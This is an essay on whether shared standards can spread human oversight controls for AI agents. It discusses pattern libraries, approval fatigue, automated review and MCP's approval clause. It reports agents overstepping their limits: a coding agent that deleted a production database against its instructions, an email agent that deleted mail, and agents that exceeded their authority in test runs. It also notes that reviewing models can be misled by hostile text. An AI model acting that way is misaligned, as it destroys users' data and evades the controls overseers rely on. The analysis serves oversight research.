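# Whether shared design standards can spread AI oversight practices across industry

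## What oversight standards for AI agents ask for, and how standards spread

Oversight standards for AI agents are published designs, technical specifications and legal rules for the controls people use to supervise those agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision by calling tools or operating software. It may edit files, send email or change a company's servers. The person who set the task can oversee the agent only through the controls the product provides, such as approval prompts, stop buttons and activity logs. Researchers, companies and standards bodies now publish shared versions of these controls and hope that product makers will adopt them. It is an open question whether makers will do so and whether the controls will then work. Much of the evidence comes from older fields where shared standards have long records.

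A database deletion in April 2026 shows how many companies are involved in these controls. PocketOS is a small firm whose software runs car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, described how a coding agent wiped the firm's production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by Railway, a cloud company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion happened on 24 April and took nine seconds. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data.

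No one was asked to confirm the deletion at any point, and several companies' choices contributed to that. Anthropic trains the model, and training can make a model more likely to seek confirmation before a sensitive action. Cursor controls whether its tool stops before running a command, and it offers an auto-run setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. Railway's part is the best documented, because the company explained it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab recounts that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent a delete command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the host instructions. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but its process for issuing them did not make clear which one to pick. The API deleted the volume immediately, whereas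 a customer who clicked "delete" on Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data, and on 1 May it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that API deletions would have the same 48-hour window.

### From advice to law

From here on, human oversight means a person's ability to follow, question, stop, override or reverse what an AI system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it slightly differently, as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. The difference matters because a product can include these mechanisms and still leave its user unable to oversee it.

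Most proposals centre on an approval step, where the software halts an action until a person allows or refuses it. A written instruction to the agent is weaker because the agent can violate it, whereas an approval step built into the software does not depend on the model's memory. At PocketOS, an agent ran a destructive command even though its instructions prohibited this unless someone explicitly asked. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells a similar case from February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an open-source agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The agent had followed this rule for weeks on a small test inbox. On the much larger real inbox, the rule apparently dropped out of the model's working memory as the software compressed the mail to fit, and the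 agent began deleting emails. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. SmarterArticles also reports that in October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of test runs.

Designs for such controls circulate as pattern libraries and interface standards. A pattern library is a published collection of reusable interface designs that developers may copy or adapt. For example, *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) draws six patterns from 22 existing agent systems. An interface standard is a shared specification of how software must or should behave towards users or other software.

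These documents also differ in how binding they are. A pattern library is guidance, so a developer can take half of a design and change the rest, and nobody can show that the product breaks the rules. A voluntary specification is worded exactly enough to check a product against, but a maker who ignores it breaks no law. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely supported open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, is a voluntary specification. A standard has legal backing when a law requires firms to follow it or rewards them for doing so. A voluntary specification can gain that backing without any change to its text once a law cites it, as happened with the website accessibility criteria known as WCAG.

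### Three tests for a standard

A list of companies that support a standard reveals little about whether anyone can oversee their products. Three things have to go right.

- **Adoption:** the maker says that the product follows or supports the standard.
- **Faithful implementation:** the product does what the standard asks under its defaults, meaning the settings it has before anyone changes them.
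- **Effective oversight:** the person using the control notices bad actions and stops them.

Superficial compliance means showing visible signs of following a standard without the behaviour that the standard is for, and it need not involve any wish to deceive. Railway before May 2026 is a fair example. Abdelwahab describes the company's philosophy as one in which "every action is undo-able". This was the company's own principle rather than a shared standard, but the failure was of the same kind. The dashboard followed the principle, but the API, which agents tend to use, did not. Another customer had already lost a volume through the API on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the recovery window covered only dashboard deletions, and quoted the API documentation's warning that deletion was permanent. Anyone who read the documentation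 could therefore have known about the gap.

Suppose a coding agent passes both tests. By default, it stops before every command, shows the command in full and waits for approval. On a long task, its user sees dozens of these prompts, nearly all harmless, and by the fortieth is pressing "allow" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence that this happens with real agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The user is also trying to get a job done, and has to judge each step as an expert would while following a plan that moves faster than anyone can read.

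Checking whether the second test is met requires an inspector. Feng and colleagues want policymakers to work with AI safety institutes and independent evaluators on tests of whether a design pattern is present and behaves as expected. Checking the third requires observing people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, or checking whether reviewers spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. They concede that this is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

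### Why makers take up a standard

A standard can spread for four reasons: makers may find it useful themselves, products that ignore it may not work with other software, buyers may insist on it, or the law may penalize makers who don't follow it. Some of these reasons apply more strongly than others to an approval step.

A product that asks before deleting a database can spare its maker an angry customer and bad press. Feng and colleagues think developers already have strong incentives to adopt their patterns, since the patterns make agents easier to use, and they note that many developers show an agent's reasoning without any rule requiring it. Far fewer show whether the sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent works, is still sealed. Feng and colleagues want regulation even for the popular patterns, in case developers remove them "out of convenience, market pressures, or A/B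 testing". A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product on live users, looks like a particular danger for approval steps. Each prompt takes a few seconds, but the disaster it prevents may come once in thousands of actions, so a short trial will register the delay and probably miss the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agent developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput.

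The need to interoperate helps technical standards spread in general, but it does nothing to spread approval steps. A program that receives a command works equally well whether or not a person saw the command first. Railway's API handled the agent's request just as it would have handled one from a deployment script. In this case, interoperability even worked against an approval step, because automated scripts relied on the API to act as soon as it had checked their credentials, and a confirmation prompt would have left them waiting with no one there to respond.

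Railway's fix avoided this problem. Delaying the real deletion by 48 hours doesn't slow the agent or break any scripts, which may help explain why the company could ship the fix within about a week. When an action can be reversed, allowing people to undo it is less disruptive than requiring approval first. This doesn't work for a payment that has cleared or an email that someone has read.

The remaining pressure for approval steps comes from buyers and the law. A company buying an agent can demand them in the contract, but at purchase it sees a list of features and needs some way to find out how the product behaves by default. Some places enforce oversight by law. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene and override, but only for high-risk systems, which do not obviously include an everyday coding assistant. For many agents, then, the approval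 step depends on the maker's own interest and on what customers think to ask for, and the step constantly slows the agent down.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many formal structures, such as departments, policies and procedures, exist because society regards them as the proper way to run an organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, and improves the odds of survival, whether or not they help with production. But they may also interfere with production. Organisations tend to respond by decoupling the structure from the work, which means they keep the structure on display, let daily activity diverge from it, and relax internal coordination and control so that the two seldom conflict.

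Decoupling is compatible with very wide adoption. The review *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* describes a theory in which organisations grow more alike as they conform to the same expectations, while separating their formal structure from their productive activity. The theory predicts that the number of adopters will rise even if nothing else changes.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the research that followed and argued that it was too narrow to look only at the gap between policy and practice. Pressure for accountability had grown, and more organisations were doing what their policies said. But an organisation can follow a prescribed practice faithfully without achieving the intended result. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, discuss these two problems as "policy–practice"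 and "means–ends" decoupling. Under the tests above, policy–practice decoupling is adoption without faithful implementation, and the user who presses "allow" forty times is a case of means–ends decoupling. An inspector who checks only that the prompt appears will detect the first problem but miss the second.

Decoupling can also happen without a plan. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded locally without coordinating, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. Railway's undo window is present on the dashboard but missing from what the company calls a legacy endpoint, a gap that looks unplanned.

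### The chemical industry's code

The best-known statistical test of a voluntary industry code concerns Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each firm's reputation depended on how the others behaved.

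*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the programme worked. Every member of the association had to sign up. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no performance levels. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing waste reduction without specifying an amount, and a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short.

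King and Lenox could measure results because US law makes factories report their toxic emissions publicly. They assembled records for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. To compare unlike chemicals they weighted each by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To compare unlike factories they estimated, for each line of business and each year, the emissions one would expect from a plant of a given size:

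expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant's score was its actual emissions minus this figure, standardised, so a positive score meant the plant was dirtier than its peers. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. King and Lenox then examined which firms belonged to Responsible Care, and whether members' emissions improved faster from year to year than non-members'.

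Members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they also polluted more than was typical for their line of business. They improved no faster than other firms, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly by a statistically significant margin. The difference was not significant in a stricter model that compared each firm only with itself over time, but that model's estimate relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore urged caution about any claim that the code did harm, but were more confident that it had not sped up members' improvement. They also suggested that members might have reported their emissions more scrupulously, which would have made them look worse than they were.

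Their explanation has two parts. If an association cannot keep poor performers out, those firms have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like everyone else. If it cannot observe effort, members can adopt the outward form and skip the work. They contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which was backed by a government regulator that could shut plants down. They conclude that a code probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". This hypothesis is sensible, but it is drawn from one failure and one reported success. Testing it on AI agents would be hard, because it would require comparable records from many firms of what their agents did and when a person had the chance to refuse.

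By 2002, the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, all members had to be certified by an outside party. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King cited a federal government report that credited the research with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. King also listed impartial evaluation among the features of programmes that work.

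The evidence on certification is still discouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the 2005 change had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These null results do not prove that the audits achieved nothing, but they count against the idea that adding an auditor is enough. One possible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a management system exists even if the system has little effect on emissions.

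The original code did not fail on every measure. Economists who later accounted for the kinds of firm that choose to join found that, before certification, members' plants polluted more but had fewer accidents. This is roughly what one would expect if firms carried out the parts of the code that served them, since an explosion wrecks the owner's own plant while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. The programme continues, and 3E's *The American Chemistry Council reports banner year for Responsible Care program* counted more than 150 participating companies in 2023, with declines in certain emissions and in injury rates. Those declines are hard to credit to the code without matching figures for non-members, because toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during the decade that King and Lenox studied, when members were improving no faster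 than other firms.

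## Design pattern libraries for controlling AI agents

Chemical firms appear to have followed the parts of their code that benefited them, and Feng and colleagues expect AI agent companies to do something similar. How far ease of use alone will lead companies to adopt their patterns depends on what each pattern involves, and most involve a good deal that the user never sees.

### Six patterns

Feng and colleagues took screenshots of 22 agent systems, labelled each interface element by its function and grouped the elements that did similar jobs into six patterns. The systems included commercial products such as Cursor, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and ChatGPT Agent, but nine of the 22 came with academic papers, and several of those were research prototypes. The patterns are therefore more useful for seeing what designers have thought of than for estimating how common each design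 is.

The most familiar pattern shows the agent's reasoning, plans and actions as a sequence of steps, either in the chat or next to the agent's cursor. Some systems also let the user edit the plan before the agent starts. The list of actions can be exact, because the software can record each command as it runs. The reasoning is less reliable, because the model writes it and it may not match the process that produced the action. Each step needs enough detail for the user to judge it, but too much is tiring to read.

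Control transfer lets the user interrupt the agent or take over from it. In OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, the user can hover over the agent's browser window and take control. The developer has to decide whether the software should then abort the action under way, finish the current step or roll back what the agent has just done. Stopping with only half of a set of files moved could be worse than not stopping at all. The control also has to be within reach. Summer Yue, for example, could not halt OpenClaw from her phone.

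Watch mode applies on sensitive pages, such as a bank's website or an email inbox. The agent continues only under the user's direct supervision and collects less information than usual. Operator, for instance, stops taking its regular screenshots. Watch mode depends on software that recognises sensitive pages. If the software misses one, the agent may capture private data, and if it raises too many false alarms, the user has to keep returning to supervise. Feng and colleagues compare the pattern to Tesla's driver assistance, where drivers must keep their hands on the wheel but may still not be paying attention.

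User-set rules, including approval steps, specify how the agent must carry out consequential actions and when it must ask first. A user's rule overrides settings such as Cursor's auto-run. The software has to apply each rule to commands the user did not foresee and catch malicious rules that switch off built-in safeguards. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent could subtly nudge people towards approving its requests.

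Editable memory lets users read, correct and delete the notes an agent keeps about them, including preferences inferred from earlier sessions. Without this control, a wrong inference or a private detail can carry over into later tasks. A deleted note has to disappear from everything the agent consults, not just the settings page. Feng and colleagues suggest limiting the number of clicks needed to reach the memory settings, so that developers cannot bury them in a menu.

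In the last pattern, the interface shows the user that the agent is working in a sandbox and whether the isolation still holds, for example by giving the sandbox's age and any evidence that activity has leaked out. This requires monitoring that can detect a breakout, and researchers have not settled which measurements to use. With a poor measurement, users would trust a sandbox that had already failed.

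In each of these patterns, the interface is easier to build than the mechanism behind it. For example, a developer could add a stop button that freezes the display while the job keeps running, and the product would still match a short description of control transfer.

### How teams use pattern libraries

Large technology companies were publishing design libraries for AI products before agents became common. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, first published in 2019, condenses more than 20 years of research into 18 guidelines. A design library gives examples of each one, and a workbook helps teams decide which to apply. Apple and Google published their own guidelines. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared what the three companies emphasised and merged their advice into a single public list that anyone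 could extend.

Google's version, the People + AI Guidebook, combines design advice with patterns, case studies, a workshop kit and a glossary. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people who had used the guidebook, from 23 product teams at 14 organisations. Interviewees often talked about their colleagues, although the researchers had mainly expected to hear how the guidebook had shaped products. The interviewees had used it to teach people about AI, write their own company's guidelines, get different departments to agree, and win support for designing around users' needs. They also wanted more help at the start of a project, when a team decides which problem to solve with AI.

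These benefits are real, but they don't amount to a working control. Yildirim and colleagues did not set out to measure whether products improved. They recruited only people who already knew the guidebook, 16 of whom worked at Google, so the study cannot show how many teams ignore such advice. They also did not manage to recruit any engineers, who write the code behind a stop button. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) looked at the gap between designers and engineers. Practitioners reported inventing makeshift ways to share low-level technical details because the two groups had no common one. Google's *Case Studies* presents products designed "with or in the spirit of the Guidebook", so it is unclear whether the guidebook changed any of them.

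Newer libraries address some of these complaints. *What Should I Do?* (2026) derives guidelines from a survey of 860 Microsoft developers about where, why and how they wanted AI support in their work. Some of the guidelines pair a use of AI with a requirement the AI must meet. Others limit or prohibit AI in certain kinds of work, which is relevant to the early decision that Google's interviewees found hard.

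*Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux et al., 2025) describes a framework from Cisco that comes with working software. The framework has five principles (control, clarity, recovery, collaboration and traceability) and a kit of ready-made interface components. Installing a component copies its complete source code into the developer's project, where the developer can change anything, including the file containing the agent's instructions for filling in the component. This spares designers and engineers much of the work of translating for each other. It also means two products can both use the framework and behave quite differently. The company that ships a product can inspect its copy of the code, but customers usually can't.

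Cloud providers also publish guidance for developers who run agents on their services. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* focuses on which actions should wait for human approval. As a baseline, an agent may read data freely, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need a stricter procedure. AWS warns that reviewers will rubber-stamp requests if every action is sent to them. It recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. If nobody responds in time, the software should normally block the action. A standing permission should cover one specific command or resource, not a whole type of operation.

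Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives similar advice more briefly, mostly as code to copy. It describes three kinds of pause: those added by the developer of an outside tool connected through MCP, by the developer of the application, and by the developer of a coding agent. In the coding example, the software stops before using a tool only if the developer has marked that tool as needing approval. The sample code marks one tool, which creates an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer who adapts the code and forgets to mark a deletion tool will get no prompt before a deletion.

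Another Cloudflare sample shows how copied code can follow a guideline without achieving its purpose. Cloudflare recommends keeping a record of every approval decision, but the "Approve" button in its sample approval screen always submits the approver's name as "admin", regardless of who presses it. Most developers would presumably replace this placeholder before release. If they didn't, the program would still run, but the company's log would not show who gave each approval.

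### What makers build without being required to

Feng and colleagues argue that regulators should begin with the patterns that contribute least to usability, which puts sandbox health ahead of visible reasoning. This would be an efficient use of regulation, because a rule changes most where makers would otherwise do nothing. The argument assumes that makers adopt the patterns users like without being required to, which could be tested by checking whether those patterns are widespread in products where no rule requires them.

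*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data for that test, though Kevin Feng is an author of both studies. It documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms that automate business tasks. Coding tools qualified only if people could also use them for general work.

| Control | Agents that document it, out of 30 |
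|---|---|
| Pause or stop | 20 |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed traces | 6 |
| Sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Watch mode | 5 |

The figures partly support the premise. A pause or stop is the most common control, and users obviously want one. But only 16 of the 30 agents have a documented way to view their reasoning, which was supposed to be the easy case. Four agents that run autonomously have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

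One likely reason is that usability matters only when someone is using the product. Enterprise agents often start work when an email arrives or a database record changes, with no one at a screen. Customers who build an agent on HubSpot Breeze, for example, choose whether its actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, also gave users little chance to intervene once a task began.

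Demand for usability also gives developers more reason to build the visible parts of a control than the hidden parts. A buyer can see a stop button in a demonstration, but the value of halting cleanly in the middle of a payment becomes clear only when something goes wrong. Demand for usability discourages approval steps, since each one interrupts the user. The advice to start where incentives are weakest still seems right to me as a principle of regulation, but it applies better to parts of patterns than to whole patterns.

 

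Staufer and colleagues read public documents, tried demonstrations where they could and wrote to the companies. They did not run experiments on the agents, so these counts do not measure how the products behave. The researchers entered "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents. An agent marked "None found" for a stop control may therefore have one that is not publicly documented.

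Two accounts of Comet seem to conflict. Staufer and colleagues found no way for users to intervene during a task, but Shape of AI, an online pattern library, describes a glow around any page where Comet's assistant is active and prominent controls on the main screen. The accounts may describe different versions, or the controls may do less than they appear to. Someone would have to start a task and try to stop it to find out. A review could also make the opposite error and credit a company for a documented stop button that fails to halt the agent cleanly. Of the three tests, the Index comes closest to measuring adoption.

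Information on safety was even scarcer. The Index has eight fields per agent for safety, evaluation and social impact, or 240 in all, and 135 of them were empty. The share of empty fields was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only system with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one each. Of the 30 agents, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information on outside testing. Some of that testing may have been done privately, but undocumented safeguards are of little help to customers choosing between products.

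### Whether people catch bad actions

Even a control that works perfectly needs a capable person to use it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in command of their faculties (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. A stop button gives the overseer the power to intervene, and a good activity log provides some of the knowledge, but neither does much to make a reviewer less tired or more motivated.

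Faas and colleagues saw this in workshops where small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers. Many participants tried to check every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Approval prompts require much the same kind of work.

In 2026, developers began publishing figures on how people respond to these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. High approval rates alone do not prove that users are careless. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%, and a reviewer who never reads anything will approve 100%. To tell the two apart, someone has to plant a dangerous command and see whether the reviewer approves it, as Mitchell and colleagues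 recommend.

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that auto mode had allowed, and neither caught the remaining 110.

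Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Some may have assumed that the agent knew what it was doing (automation bias). Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. People guarding their own company's database might well do better. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison, so a replication by an outside group, with developers working on their own code, would be very useful.

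Many users have meanwhile switched off some or all of the approval prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". Users wrote these rules themselves, and the rules grant the broad standing permissions that AWS advises against, so an agent that ships with a faithful approval step as its default can lose it within a week.

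Human supervision seems to help agents avoid manipulative web design, but it has drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or a misleading question. Without supervision, the agents often failed to notice the trick, or noticed it and carried on with the task anyway. When a person could observe, override and resume the agent, as in Operator's watch mode, the person and agent together avoided more of the tricks. The supervisors still fell for some of them, their attention narrowed, and the work was mentally demanding. There is less evidence on whether showing users the agent's reasoning helps. According to Shape of AI, users ignore it in most cases, and it may be useful mainly for working out afterwards what went wrong.

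Mitchell and colleagues expect human oversight of agents to get worse with practice, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which observed that as a machine takes over more of the work, operators lose their skill and their grasp of the situation, and so are least prepared when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them. A tired reviewer's quick approvals would then reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.

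Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction at important moments:** reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.
- **Better-designed decisions:** the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together.
- **Monitoring of reviewers:** planted errors and other checks show when attention is slipping.
- **Training:** people regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that they can still judge it.
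- **Scheduling:** breaks, rotations and shifts limit fatigue.
- **Role design:** the reviewer does not profit from the approval and has no output target that punishes scrutiny.

Only some of these measures can go into a pattern library. A toolmaker can build in friction and batch review, but an employer has to arrange the shifts and change the targets. A programmer working alone can't separate the roles of user and overseer. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that early evidence suggests people dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much, so a toolmaker who adds friction may lose customers to one who doesn't.

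Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, while an agent acts, so its user has to keep track of a plan that is already running. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that people rarely study them closely. The evidence that reviewers miss things today is much stronger than the evidence that reviewing agents makes them worse over the years, which comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from people's own reports.

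### Fewer prompts and automated review

If people read most approval prompts carelessly, a product could show fewer of them and choose better moments to ask. Data from Claude Code suggests this could help: its users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives users something to have an opinion about. The higher rejection rate shows that users read the plans, but not that they spot danger in them, because they may have wanted a different feature or approach.

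The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, users go from interrupting about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer checking each step and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. That makes the stop control and the activity log more important than the approval prompt.

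Automated review goes further and hands most approvals to a second AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor all introduced versions of it in 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model allowed 713 and refused 7. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user, who therefore saw 3 requests instead of 720. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

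All three companies publish safety tests or describe how they ran them, and the results are encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic tested its check on a smaller but more realistic set of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had overstepped, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change was not permission to overwrite the project's history. The check is designed to block actions such as searching for other access tokens after a login error, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

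Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands because a model graded the sessions and users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

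A shared standard would have to settle whether a language model may approve an agent's actions and what that model may read. AWS advises developers not to let a model decide an action's risk if it has read the same untrusted content as the request, because hostile text could persuade it that the action is harmless. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision. Anthropic does use a model, but shows it only the user's messages and the proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Cursor's reviewer can open files to check what a script does before allowing it, which helps it judge the script but presumably also exposes it to anything an attacker has written in those files. Trębacz and colleagues concede that testers have misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. They add that it cannot see what an agent does inside the sandbox and does not protect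 against a model that hides its intentions.

Cursor made automated review the default for new users, and Anthropic did the same in August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Feng and colleagues had feared that makers would drop controls for convenience, and these companies have dropped a human approval step that slowed their products down. But they also have evidence that automated review catches more problems. If Anthropic's experiment is any guide, a standard requiring a person to approve every command would protect users less than the automated review it ruled out. But if the standard accepted any automated substitute, each company would decide for itself whether its own was good enough.

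Users still have a role in this arrangement, but a much smaller one. Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. People may well read occasional requests more carefully than frequent ones. But Mitchell and colleagues' account of automation suggests that someone who has approved nothing for hours may no longer know enough about the task to answer. The published tests measure how well the automated reviewer performs, but not how people handle the few requests that still reach them.

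## The human approval clause in the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each designed approval controls for their own products. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which thousands of programs use, has always included a recommendation that a person be able to refuse a tool call. In 2026, two research teams read the code of many of these programs to find out whether they follow the recommendation.

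### How a tool call works

MCP splits the work between two kinds of program. The host is the application a person works in, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it runs the AI model. A server offers the model tools, for example to search a calendar, read a file or delete a database. A host can connect to several servers at once. Each call goes through four steps:

1. The host requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts.
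2. The host passes this list to the model along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The host sends the call to the server, which runs the tool.
4. The server returns the result. The host gives it to the model, which may then choose another tool.

None of these steps requires a person, but the software can involve one at two points. The host can pause before the third step, show the user the call and wait for an answer. The server can also hold a call it has received and send back a question for the user, which is called elicitation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server replies that it needs more input, and the host shows the user the question, which they can accept, decline or dismiss. The host then repeats the original call with the answer attached.

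A host lists the features it supports in each request, and a server must not send the host an elicitation question unless elicitation is on that list. If it is not, the server can either run the tool without confirmation or refuse to run it, and the specification does not prescribe which.

Servers can also label their tools, using what MCP calls annotations. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers describe four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. By default, a tool with no labels is treated as one that may destroy data and contact outside systems. But a dishonest server can label a deletion tool as read-only, so hosts must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers,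 one of MCP's two creators, asked how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it.

### What "SHOULD" means

The approval clause appears in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tool calls. For safety and security, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. Applications should also show which tools the model can use, signal when it uses one, and ask for confirmation.

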